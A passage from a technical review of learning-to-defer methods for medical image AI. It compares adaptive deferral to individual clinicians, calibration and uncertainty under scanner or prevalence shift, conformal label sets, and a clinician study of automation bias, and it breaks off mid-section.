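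The model assumes that doctors come from a population. Chance picks a doctor $E$, who then makes a diagnosis $M$ that depends on the image $x$, the true condition $Y$ and the doctor's own habits:

$$E \sim p(E), \qquad M \sim p(M \mid x, Y, E).$$

If all mistakes cost the same and a review is free, the best rule is to defer whenever

$$\max_k P(Y=k \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x, E).$$

This is Mozannar and Sontag's rule, except that the right-hand side also depends on which doctor is on duty. Without that information, a system can only use the average of the right-hand side over the population of doctors. Suppose two doctors work equally often, and on some kind of lesion one is right 95% of the time, the other 55% and the software 70%. The doctors average 75%, so a rule based on their average accuracy always defers on these lesions and gets 75% right. A rule that uses each doctor's own accuracy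 defers only to the better one and gets 82.5% right. If both doctors were right 75% of the time, the two rules would do equally well.

To represent a doctor, a network $\gamma$ turns each of her $B$ demonstrations into a vector, and the system averages the vectors:

$$\psi_E = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \gamma(x_b, y_b, m_b).$$

Here $y_b$ is the confirmed diagnosis and $m_b$ is the clinician's. The deferral score depends on the new image and $\psi_E$, while the class scores depend only on the image. $\psi_E$ summarises the support set in the same way as a neural process, so adapting to a new clinician requires no gradient steps.

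A plain average can record how well the clinician does on each condition, but it may lose finer differences. Tailor and colleagues therefore add cross-attention, which gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble the current image. Suppose she was right on only 30 of 50 past cases, but on all five dark lesions with a smooth border. When another such lesion appears, attention gives those five cases the most weight, and the system may defer to her despite her overall record.

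Tailor and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which trains a system for the average expert and then takes a few gradient steps on the new expert's demonstrations. This method took 248 seconds to process 5,000 images, compared with 15 for the encoder. Speed would matter less in a clinic, which would fine-tune once per doctor, whereas the experiment drew a new expert for every small batch of images.

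### Tests with simulated experts

The main tests used everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. The system received 50 demonstrations from each expert, or 140 for skin lesions. Tailor and colleagues trained it with ten experts, then replaced five of them with new ones for evaluation.

All the experts were synthetic. Each was always right on one class, or on five classes for traffic signs. On any other class, the expert gave the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed at random. A low $p$ produces specialists with little in common, while $p = 0.95$ makes the experts nearly identical.

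Adapting to the expert helped most at $p = 0.1$, and the advantage over the average rule shrank as the experts became more alike. The encoder did better than fine-tuning. Attention beat the plain average in a separate test where each expert was reliable only on certain subclasses, such as some kinds of vehicle, and the demonstrations didn't label those subclasses.

The gains are largest at $p = 0.1$. With seven skin conditions, this means an expert is right on every case of one condition and on about 23% of cases of the other six, which doesn't resemble a dermatology department. Tailor and colleagues justify learning from a population because radiologists share training and certification. But shared training also makes doctors more alike, and adapting gains least when doctors are alike.

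The new skin-lesion experts probably also resembled those seen in training. Each expert specialises in one of seven conditions, so if the specialities were drawn at random, a new expert had about a 79% chance of sharing one with an expert from training. When the number of deferrals was limited, the encoder kept its advantage on skin lesions with the most varied experts but lost it with more similar ones.

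### Deferring without any demonstrations

A locum may start work before anyone has collected demonstrations from her. Tailor and colleagues tested this case on everyday photographs by giving the deferral network a vector of zeros in place of $\psi_E$. The system then deferred only about 1% of cases, which they consider appropriate because not deferring is safe when the system knows nothing about the expert.

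Whether refusing to defer is safe depends on how well the software performs alone. Under the losses given earlier for the clinic, a patient with a 5% chance of condition B has an expected loss of about 4.8 if the software decides. Review by a doctor with a 10% error rate lowers this to about 3.0, so refusing to defer harms the patient on average. If the doctor's error rate is 30%, the expected loss with review is about 4.9, and the software should decide.

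The experiment used $p = 0.95$, which by the main text's definition makes the experts right about 96% of the time, yet the system rarely deferred to them. (The paper's appendix contradicts the main text by calling this the most diverse setting.) The low deferral rate was also an accident of training. The network had always received demonstrations and had never learned how to handle the zeros that replaced them, so another network might defer every case.

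Tailor and colleagues offer a better fallback, a second system trained for the average expert. A clinic whose software is still unproven could also keep its existing practice and have the new doctor see every patient until she has provided demonstrations.

### A rare condition after twenty demonstrations

The doctor could provide demonstrations by diagnosing historical cases in a warm-up before her shift. Suppose she diagnoses 20 random cases and one in ten patients has condition B. She gets 17 of the 18 A cases right and both B cases. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, then after $t$ correct answers out of $n$ her accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters $1+t$ and $1+n-t$.

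| Condition | Right | Average estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 18 | 90% | 74–99% |
| B | 2 of 2 | 75% | 29–99% |

She got both B cases right, but a doctor of almost any skill level could have done so. One who recognises 90% of B cases would get both right 81% of the time, and one who recognises 70% would do so 49% of the time. Under the clinic's cost table, the software should defer some patients to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on both conditions, but none to a reviewer who is right 70% of the time on either.

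Records from earlier doctors can narrow the range. Suppose the clinic uses them to estimate an accuracy on B of about 80%, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten cases. After her two correct answers, the estimate becomes 83%, with a range of 59–98%. Without those records, the clinic would need ten B cases from her, nine of them right, to get the same range. But a prior learned from other doctors can be wrong about her, just as a prior learned from other tasks can be wrong about the clinic's scanner. Since the warm-up uses cases with known diagnoses, the clinic can include more cases of B.

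### Training when most expert decisions are missing

Tailor and colleagues' method needs only a few example decisions from a new doctor, but many from the doctors it trains on. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes two earlier ways to handle missing expert annotations. One trains a separate model for each expert to fill in their missing decisions, which takes a lot of training when the staff is large. The other, probabilistic learning to defer, handles several experts with incomplete records but cannot adapt to a new expert.

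Their own method trains one model to predict, from a few demonstrations, whether a given expert would be right about another image. When the model's prediction for a slightly altered image has at least 95% confidence, that prediction becomes the training target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. After training, the model generates a decision for every expert on every image, using the true label if it predicts the expert would be right and a random wrong label otherwise. A system like Tailor and colleagues' then trains on these generated decisions.

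With 100 real decisions per expert on small everyday photographs, the best version reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. The rule for the average expert reached 85.8%, so adapting to individuals added 3.3 points of the 12.8-point gain. The classifier was deliberately weak so that the experts could improve on it.

The ten synthetic experts made the task easier than it would be with doctors. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so one example per class is enough to show where an expert is reliable. Real doctors are right on some cases of a condition and wrong on others, and Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent errors in the first few demonstrations can severely degrade their method's performance.

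Weaker experts exposed another problem. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with never deferring:

| Classes the expert always gets right | Encoder with attention | Encoder | Fine-tuning | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −3.6 points | −0.9 | −12.3 | −11.8 |
| 5 of 10 | +4.9 | +4.4 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| 8 of 10 | +12.7 | +12.9 | +9.4 | +9.3 |

With the weakest experts, all four systems did worse than the classifier alone. An ideal rule would never do worse, because it could leave every case to the classifier.

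### Expert-agnostic and identity-free deferral

If most of the doctors an encoder trains on are good at melanoma, it may learn the shortcut of deferring whenever the melanoma part of a doctor's record looks strong, and then fail with a doctor whose strength is another condition. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2026) removes the names of the conditions from the deferral network's input. It revises their 2025 work on expert-agnostic learning to defer, which already described each expert with an explicit Bayesian model. In the 2025 version, they reported gains of 4% to 28% over the next best method for unseen experts in settings where experts differed widely.

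The details and figures of the 2026 version come from a third-party summary, Paper Notes' *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*. For each condition, the method estimates the doctor's accuracy with a beta distribution, as in the warm-up example. The deferral network then receives six numbers:

- the classifier's confidence in its own top choice and in the doctor's best condition;
- the doctor's estimated accuracy on each of those two conditions;
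- the variance of each estimate.

Renaming or reordering the conditions leaves all six unchanged. In the warm-up example, raw percentages would rank B as the doctor's best condition, with 100% to A's 94%, but the beta estimates rank A first, with 90% to B's 75%.

Training also accounts for the uncertainty. It rewards deferral only on cases of the condition the doctor is estimated to diagnose best, and weights that reward by the estimated accuracy minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of one, the weight is 0.83 for a doctor with 17 correct diagnoses out of 18 and 0.56 for one with 2 out of 2. This needs only the demonstrations. On a blood-cell dataset, the method used 120 decisions per expert, while Tailor and colleagues' method needed 11,959.

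Paper Notes gives the following averages of system accuracy over a range of deferral limits, for experts whose skills varied strongly between classes and differed from those in training:

| Images | Identity-free | Best version of Tailor and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Blood cells | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Noisy everyday photographs | 0.66 | 0.63 |

When experts had more even skills, all the methods performed about equally. The design also gives up what attention offered, because it assumes that a doctor is equally good on every image of a condition. And choosing her best condition reliably can take many cases. A guarantee in the paper requires

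$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

demonstrations per condition, where $K$ is the number of conditions, $\delta$ the accepted chance of error and $\Delta$ the lead of her best condition over the next. For seven skin conditions, a 5% chance of error and a lead of 10 percentage points, that is about 1,130 per condition. The bound is cautious, but it shows how far a few demonstrations are from settling the question.

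### Choosing a doctor with conformal sets

A hospital with several doctors on duty also has to choose whom to ask. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues find in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that existing training losses for several experts work less well as the number of experts grows and suppress rare specialists, so the trained system can overlook a useful one.

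Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a deferral rule altogether. They compute a conformal label set $\Gamma$ for each case. If it holds one label, the software decides. If it holds several, the case goes to the doctor with the highest "segregativity", which is her accuracy on past cases where both the true label and her answer were in the set:

$$\varsigma = \frac{\text{cases with } y \in \Gamma \text{ and } m = y}{\text{cases with } y \in \Gamma \text{ and } m \in \Gamma}.$$

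A new doctor can join once she has provided demonstrations, without any retraining.

The score ignores answers outside the set, which is dangerous. Suppose the set is {melanoma, mole}. One doctor labelled all ten moles correctly but recognised only four of ten melanomas, calling the other six harmless keratoses. The score drops those six cases and gives her 14 out of 14. A colleague who labelled nine of ten correctly for each condition, and whose two errors mistook one condition for the other, scores 18 out of 20. The patient would therefore go to the first doctor, even though she missed most of the melanomas.

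On skin lesions, the method was slightly more accurate than the best trained alternative with two of three networks, and slightly less accurate with the third. With one network, it reached 89.6% accuracy against 89.2%, but it deferred 39% of cases while the alternative deferred 15%. It used 840 decisions per expert instead of 8,000. Of the 840, 140 measured the expert's skill and 700 helped to set the conformal target.

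Bary and colleagues' claim of up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations comes from tests on everyday photographs. Their method used 1,500 decisions per expert, and they estimated that a trained method would need at least 17,196 to beat it reliably. If the trained method starts from a pretrained classifier, that estimate falls to 11,407 and the reduction to about 87%.

### Whose decisions the tests used

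| Study | Medical images | Source of the expert decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor and colleagues | Skin lesions | Synthetic experts |
| Ramgolam and colleagues | None | Synthetic experts |
| Strong and colleagues | Skin lesions, blood cells, liver tumours | Simulated experts; real annotators for everyday photographs |
| Bary and colleagues | Skin lesions | Synthetic experts; real annotators for everyday photographs, with extra decisions generated from their error patterns |

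None of the four tested adaptation on real clinicians' decisions. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) did use real experts' readings of chest X-rays, but it studies optional AI guidance for the doctor who receives a case, not adaptation to a new doctor. Its authors believe it was the first evaluation of learning to defer on such medical data, though CoDoC had already used real clinicians' decisions without training a network to defer. Two-stage learned deferral performed worse than the paper's own method, especially on the real readings.

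### A doctor who changes during the day

Even a doctor the system knows may soon perform differently than she did in her demonstrations. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Demonstrations from a warm-up at eight o'clock would overstate how well such a group does at noon.

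Their system adds a recurrent network that carries information from case to case and receives as input whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. They report higher accuracy than a rule that ignores time, on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, though for the photographs their accuracy followed that of real annotators over a session. Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, also present a method that learns from a stream of cases, while the set of available experts changes. They prove that the total extra loss over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average extra loss per case halves with eight times as many cases.

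In a clinic, the confirmed diagnosis may arrive days after the decision, too late to show that a doctor is tired. The system also learns about her only from the cases it defers to her. If it stops deferring to her after several mistakes in the morning, it gets no evidence of whether she has recovered by the afternoon. Sending her an occasional random case would provide that evidence, but would take up her time with a few reviews that the deferral rule would not have chosen.

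## Testing whether uncertainty tracks error under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen when the patients, scanners or diseases change. Models usually make more errors after a shift. If uncertainty rises along with the errors, the deferral rule sends more patients to a doctor, which limits the harm. If uncertainty stays low, the clinic gets confident wrong diagnoses that nobody reviews.

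### Four shifts and what could reveal them

| What changes | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The new task is unlike the training tasks | Meta-training used photographs, and the clinic has ultrasound images | Epistemic uncertainty about the features and the prior |
| Support set and query cases come from different scanners or sites | The ten labelled images come from the old scanner, the next patient's from the new one | Epistemic uncertainty that grows with distance from the labelled images |
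| Prevalence | Condition B rises from 10% to 40% of patients | The average prediction over many patients |
| A condition is absent from the support set | The patient has condition C | Epistemic uncertainty, if it reflects distance from all known classes |

Meta-learners with different features might disagree on an unfamiliar task, such as classifying ultrasound images, but a narrow prior can make them agree on a wrong answer. Leave-one-out testing on the support set is another check. In a two-class task, a score near five out of ten suggests that the meta-learner learned nothing useful for this task from earlier ones. A high score is weaker evidence that it did, because random guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time.

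Researchers often treat a change of scanner as covariate shift. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a change in the images while the chance of each diagnosis, given the image, stays the same. Epistemic uncertainty should then rise for images unlike the labelled ones, but only if the model's features capture the difference. If the new scanner also produces blurrier images, the diagnosis is harder to read from them, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise too.

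**Changed prevalence.** Here the images of each condition look the same as before, so sampled classifiers have no reason to disagree. The probabilities are wrong all the same. If prevalence moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If the share of patients with B rises from 10% to 40%, the odds of B are multiplied by six. A patient with a stated probability of 1.5% then has an 8.4% chance of B. The clinic's rule clears patients below 2%, so the software would send this patient home at an expected loss of 8.4, compared with a loss of 2 for a perfect review. The clinic can notice the change without labels, because a classifier that flags 80% of B cases and 10% of A cases would flag 17% of patients before the change and 38% after it. A new scanner could also raise the share of patients flagged, so the clinic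 would need some confirmed diagnoses to find the cause.

A softmax over conditions A and B divides 100% of the probability between them even when a lesion has a third condition, C. In a prototypical network, a typical A lesion might lie at distance 1 from A's prototype and 4 from B's, while a C lesion might lie at distances 10 and 13. Both get a 95% probability of A because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two distances. A linear classifier can do worse, since its confidence grows as an image moves away from the boundary between A and B. Sampling several classifiers doesn't guarantee a warning either, because they may all put C on the same side.

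Distance does separate the two lesions, at 1 against 10, but a clinic with few images cannot set a strict limit on it. Suppose the clinic compares each new image with ten other confirmed images of A or B, and defers the new image if it is the farthest of the eleven. An ordinary image will be the farthest one time in eleven, so this rule sends about 9% of ordinary patients to a doctor. With only ten images for comparison, the clinic cannot get a lower rate except by never deferring. Uncertainty is not a dependable substitute for distance either. *Trust Issues*, a 2020 paper on tabular medical data, reports in its subtitle that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases.

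### A test that holds out tasks and sites

Random test images from the training hospital cannot show how a system behaves after a shift. A test for a few-shot system could run as follows:

1. Set aside whole tasks and whole sites before meta-training, so that no patient, scanner or pair of conditions from the test appears in it.
2. For each held-out task, draw a support set at one site. Test the adapted model on query cases from that site and from another one. Because the support set is the same, the gap between the two results reflects the change of site.
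3. Repeat this with 1, 5, 10 and 20 shots, and with many random support sets at each number.
4. Add the other shifts one at a time. Resample the query cases to change prevalence, and include patients with a condition missing from the support set.
5. Choose the temperature, the number of training steps and the deferral threshold on familiar sites only.

Training length belongs in the last step because it affects confidence more than accuracy. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that calibration error was lowest early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their experiments used full training sets of everyday photographs and multiple-choice questions.

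Several measures are needed because each misses some problems. ECE should be computed separately for each task, since pooling tasks can hide calibration errors. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to the true label. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gave the true condition a probability of 40%, the loss for that case is 0.92, but at 1% it is 4.6. Log loss also depends on accuracy, so a rise in it doesn't show whether the confidence or the diagnoses got worse.

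For deferral, the most direct measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for error detection. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless uncertainty score and 1 for a perfect one.

Pooling sites can inflate the AUROC. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of 1,000 patients from a familiar scanner and 50% of 1,000 patients from a new one. An uncertainty score that assigns one value to every image from the familiar scanner and a higher value to every image from the new one has a pooled AUROC of 0.74. Its AUROC within each scanner is only 0.5, so it doesn't help choose which of the new scanner's patients to review.

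AUROC also doesn't depend on the deferral threshold. If a shift halves every uncertainty score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen at the old site may defer no cases. The test should record the deferral rate and the remaining errors at the threshold chosen beforehand. Confidence intervals should come from resampling tasks and sites, because three hospitals with 1,000 images each provide only three observations of the effect of changing hospitals.

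### A good average can hide a rare class

Imagine software that diagnoses 1,000 patients, each with 90% confidence:

| Diagnosis given | Patients | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 950 | 90% | 870 | 91.6% |
| Rare condition | 50 | 90% | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The overall ECE is zero, yet the software is overconfident by 30 points when it diagnoses the rare condition. Slight underconfidence on common diagnoses cancels this error because there are 19 times as many of them. Of the 50 patients diagnosed with the rare condition, 20 may get the wrong treatment, and a threshold at 85% confidence would let the software decide all 50 cases.

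Grouping patients by the diagnosis the software gave them exposes this problem, but the rare condition's group omits patients who have the condition and were given another diagnosis. The results for each condition should also include the share of true cases that the software finds and the share it misses without deferring.

### Corrupted photographs

Researchers first studied this question on a large scale with artificially corrupted images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared Bayesian and other uncertainty methods under shift. According to Salvador and colleagues, part of the benchmark tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on corrupted copies of those images. Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections applied after training, such as temperature scaling, fell short under shift, as did several other methods, but some methods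 that average over several models did surprisingly well. In slides about the study, they call ensembles the most robust method and say that about five networks are enough.

Temperature scaling uses a fixed temperature, so it cannot adjust to a shift. Suppose a network has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on clear images after scaling. On blurred images, its accuracy drops to 60% but its confidence drops only to 80%, which leaves it overconfident by 20 points. An ensemble of several networks may adjust better, because networks that agree on clear images can disagree on blurred ones. But the networks can also fail together. In the glaucoma study described earlier, an ensemble found only 4% of cases in images from a new camera.

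Salvador and colleagues tried to choose the temperature using unlabelled new images. Their method damages the labelled calibration images at several levels of severity and fits a temperature at each level. It measures the network's average confidence on the new images and uses the temperature from the level with the closest average. If average confidence is 78% on the new scanner's images, and 90%, 84%, 77% and 65% on calibration images with increasing blur, the method uses the third temperature. A simpler variant, which fits one temperature to all the damaged images together, performed about as well.

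This method works only if the network's confidence falls when its accuracy falls. If the network is confidently wrong on the new scanner, its average confidence stays near 90%, and the method selects the temperature for undamaged images. A change in prevalence can also shift the average confidence. For a clinic with 20 calibration cases, five levels of blur would produce 100 images from only 20 patients, so the fitted temperatures would remain very uncertain.

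Bohdal and colleagues' Meta-Calibration method learns how much to smooth the training labels, and normally checks calibration on clean images during training. In a second version, they used randomly corrupted images for this check. They then tested an 18-layer network on 22 held-out combinations of corruption type and severity.

| Training | Average ECE | Worst ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive focal loss | 11.3% | 58.1% |
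| Meta-Calibration, clean images | 13.8% | 58.9% |
| Meta-Calibration, corrupted images | 9.4% | 40.5% |

Bohdal and colleagues write that ordinary Meta-Calibration improved on its competitors on corrupted images, but adaptive focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already classifies well, had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE). Ordinary Meta-Calibration's ECE on clean images was only 1.4%, so its calibration on clean images was a poor guide to its calibration on corrupted ones. Checking calibration on corrupted images helped, but a worst-case ECE of 40.5% would still make a deferral threshold unsafe. The test was also easier for two corruptions, spatter and JPEG compression, because the procedure had already used milder versions of them in training.

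The same idea could work in few-shot learning. Each meta-training round could draw the support set from one scanner and the further cases from another, so that training penalises a learner whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy on the second scanner. Success probably depends on whether the shifts in training are as strong as those in use, as Bohdal and colleagues say of their own method.

### Real changes of scanner and hospital

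Damaged photographs are only a rough imitation of a new hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested natural shifts on eight datasets, four of them medical:

- mammograms from different scanners;
- chest X-rays with a different scanner, population and prevalence;
- retinal photographs with the same three changes;
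- tissue slides with different staining.

The experiments used 420 models, some trained from scratch and some starting from large pretrained models. Regularisation strength was the same throughout, because a hospital cannot tune it on images it has not yet seen.

Models that started from pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. Further tests showed that pretraining explained the difference, not the larger size of these networks. Correcting the probabilities still helped, and the most consistent correction for a single model was temperature scaling with some unrelated images added to the calibration set. The added images were photographs of textures for every dataset, including the medical ones, and there were about a tenth as many of them as calibration images. Once they were included, the choice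 of correction method made no significant difference, even though one method had been designed for shifts.

Better calibration after a shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many patients the shift affects. For example, if a correction lowers the ECE from 15% to 8% on the new scanner but raises it from 3% to 6% on the old one, it reduces the average ECE across patients only when more than 30% of them use the new scanner.

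The advice changes for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models had lower calibration error than single models. Scaling each model's probabilities before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the average worked better on familiar images. Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, each with an ordinary temperature correction, gave the best results overall.

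Two other methods helped in narrower circumstances. Among networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, but it brought no consistent benefit when followed by temperature correction. Adjusting the temperature for each image according to its distance from familiar images helped on mammograms, had little effect on several datasets, and made some corrections worse on tissue slides.

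These results support starting from a pretrained model and averaging several adapted versions of it. They don't show how to fit the correction with very few cases. A tenth of the clinic's 20 calibration images would be two texture photographs, and the fitted temperature could depend heavily on which two the clinic picked.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

Uncertainty can fail to track error on rare conditions even without a distribution shift. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from hospital records and chest X-rays. For each condition, they deferred the patients with the highest predictive entropy and measured AUROC on the rest, which is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher predicted probability than one without it.

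The main model, MedFuse, combines records and X-rays. Its average AUROC was 0.739 without deferral, but only 0.705 when averaged over deferral thresholds. A useful deferral rule should raise it. The problem was not visible in the overall ECE, which was 2.1%. Calibration error computed separately for each condition averaged 49% among patients who had the condition and 9% among those who didn't. Conditions with a high error among patients who had them tended to have poor results under deferral, in MedFuse and in two other models that combine records and X-rays.

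Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that class-dependent miscalibration undermines deferral, but their measure of it is seriously flawed because it groups patients by their true condition. If 7% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a 7% chance of having it, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet the measured error is 93% among patients with the disease and 7% among the others. For "other upper respiratory disease", MedFuse had corresponding errors of 92.1% and 5.5%, and an overall ECE of 0.7%. These figures are consistent with a calibrated model that barely distinguishes patients with the condition from those without it.

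The fall in AUROC may also have a harmless explanation. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 40% chance of disease to 100 patients and a 2% chance to another 900. Its AUROC is 0.81. Entropy is highest for the 100 higher-risk patients, so the rule defers them. The other 900 all have the same score, so the AUROC drops to 0.50. But if a perfect reviewer sees the deferred patients, deferral reduces the expected number of missed cases from 58 to 18, assuming the software diagnoses disease only above 50%.

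The study therefore shows that a low overall ECE is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are right for rare conditions, and that patients with a rare disease can get a confident "no". It doesn't prove that the models' probabilities were wrong for these conditions. Counting how many patients with rare diseases remain undiagnosed at each deferral rate would measure the danger more directly.

| Model | AUROC, no deferral | AUROC, averaged over deferral | Overall ECE |
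|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| MedFuse, rare conditions weighted more | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |
| MedFuse, group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.3% |

In the paper's introduction, the researchers attribute poorer deferral to combining data sources, but MedFuse did better under deferral than the model that used records alone. Temperature scaling did not change the ranking, so the result stayed the same. Giving rare conditions more weight in training brought the largest average gain, although the researchers found that gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. This weighting also more than doubled the overall ECE, so a clinic that uses the probabilities in a cost rule would have to correct them again.

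### Conformal sets that leave out a disease

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested conformal label sets under a real shift. They calibrated on HAM10000, a collection of magnified skin images, then tested on ISIC 2019, another skin-image collection, and PAD-UFES-20, which contains ordinary clinical photographs. The target coverage was 95%, meaning that the sets should include the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients. One method, applied to BiomedCLIP, adapts its threshold to similar calibration images. It exceeded the target on ISIC 2019 overall, with 96.4% coverage, but covered only 77.0% of patients with actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin growth.

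The class with the lowest coverage was not always rare in the calibration data, and it could change from one model to another. Akhtar and Tanveer's repair, CALCoDe, therefore looks for vulnerable classes directly:

1. On a validation set, it measures the coverage of each class and marks those below 90%. It also marks every class with fewer than ten cases.
2. On separate calibration images, it computes an extra threshold for each marked class.
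3. For a new image, it uses whichever threshold is more generous, so the repair can add labels but never remove them.
4. A separate check defers images that look too unlike the familiar ones.

The averages below cover four pretrained models. "Basic" sets add labels in order of probability up to a single threshold, and "local" is the method that missed actinic keratosis.

| Test images | Method | Coverage | Lowest class coverage | Labels per set | Deferred |
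|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Basic | 92.7% | 44.0% | 5.95 of 7 | none |
| ISIC 2019 | Local | 97.3% | 86.4% | 6.45 of 7 | none |
| ISIC 2019 | CALCoDe | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 of 7 | 13.2% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Basic | 87.2% | 69.8% | 4.40 of 5 | none |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Local | 99.8% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 | none |
| PAD-UFES-20 | CALCoDe | 99.9% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 | 32.1% |

CALCoDe protects the weakest class mainly by returning almost every label. Its prediction sets include an average of 6.71 of the seven conditions on ISIC images and practically all seven on clinical photographs. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge this limit, explaining that calibration cannot separate diseases that the model's features don't separate. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable within each protected class, so coverage measured after a shift is an empirical result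 without that guarantee.

The repair would be hard to use in a small clinic. It used about 8,000 HAM10000 images, split into four sets for its steps. Each protected class also needs at least 19 calibration cases, the usual minimum for a 95% target.

The check for unfamiliar images gave the clearest evidence that uncertainty may not respond to a shift. Its threshold should defer about 5% of familiar images. On clinical photographs, it deferred 83.2% with BiomedCLIP but only 0.9% with OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP's features did contain information about the shift, since a simple linear classifier using them distinguished the photographs from the original images with 99.8% balanced accuracy. CALCoDe had chosen CLIP's highest class probability as the score for this check because it was the best available score for detecting errors, but its AUROC for doing so on familiar validation images was 0.47, slightly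 worse than chance. Across all models and tests, the chosen scores had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.76.

The models could name seven diseases, but 2,212 of the 8,238 ISIC test images showed a different one. CALCoDe deferred an average of 13.2% of all the images, or about 1,090. Even if all of these had been among the 2,212, about half of the 2,212 would still have received a label set that could not contain the right answer.

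### Models that learn from a few examples

None of these shift studies gave a medical model a support set of five or ten images per class and then tested its uncertainty at another site. Roschewitz and colleagues and Lechuga López and colleagues trained on large datasets. Akhtar and Tanveer left their models frozen but used thousands of images to set up the deferral and calibration rules.

Two results described earlier come closer to testing this. Medical vision-language models tuned on 16 images per class had a higher ECE on images from other sources, and prompt tuning made CLIP overconfident on classes missing from the support set. Both suggest that uncertainty can still become unreliable under shift when a model is adapted from a few examples. But they concern calibration, so they don't show how well the uncertainty scores ranked errors above correct predictions after the shift.

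Unlike a model with fixed training data, a few-shot learner can take a new support set from the new scanner. The clinic can measure the benefit by adapting the same learner once with ten labelled images from the old scanner and once with ten from the new one, then testing both versions on the same new patients. If the new support set lowers the error rate from 30% to 18%, it prevents 12 errors per 100 patients, whereas temperature scaling with the same ten labels would prevent none.

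## Testing deferral with clinicians

Most estimates of how well deferral works come from simulations that, like the CoDoC tests, combine the software's answers with decisions clinicians already made. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes another retrospective test, in breast screening, where software and radiologists together had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist alone.

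Such simulations assume that a clinician who knows the model has deferred makes the same decision as she would without the model. Suppose the model decides 80% of cases and gets 95% of them right, and the clinician working alone would get 80% of the rest right. A simulation would give an overall accuracy of 92%. If the deferral notice lowers her accuracy on those cases to 73%, overall accuracy falls only to 90.6%, but wrong diagnoses among the deferred patients rise from 20 to 27 per hundred.

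### A survey of 259 hospital clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, even when it is wrong. The clinicians read descriptions of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses.

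An AI model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each cause, which made 135 predictions. Jabbour and colleagues marked 28 of them as potentially harmful because they were mostly wrong. Each clinician then worked through nine cases:

1. The first three came with no AI predictions.
2. The other six came with predictions, and three of those six included at least one harmful prediction.
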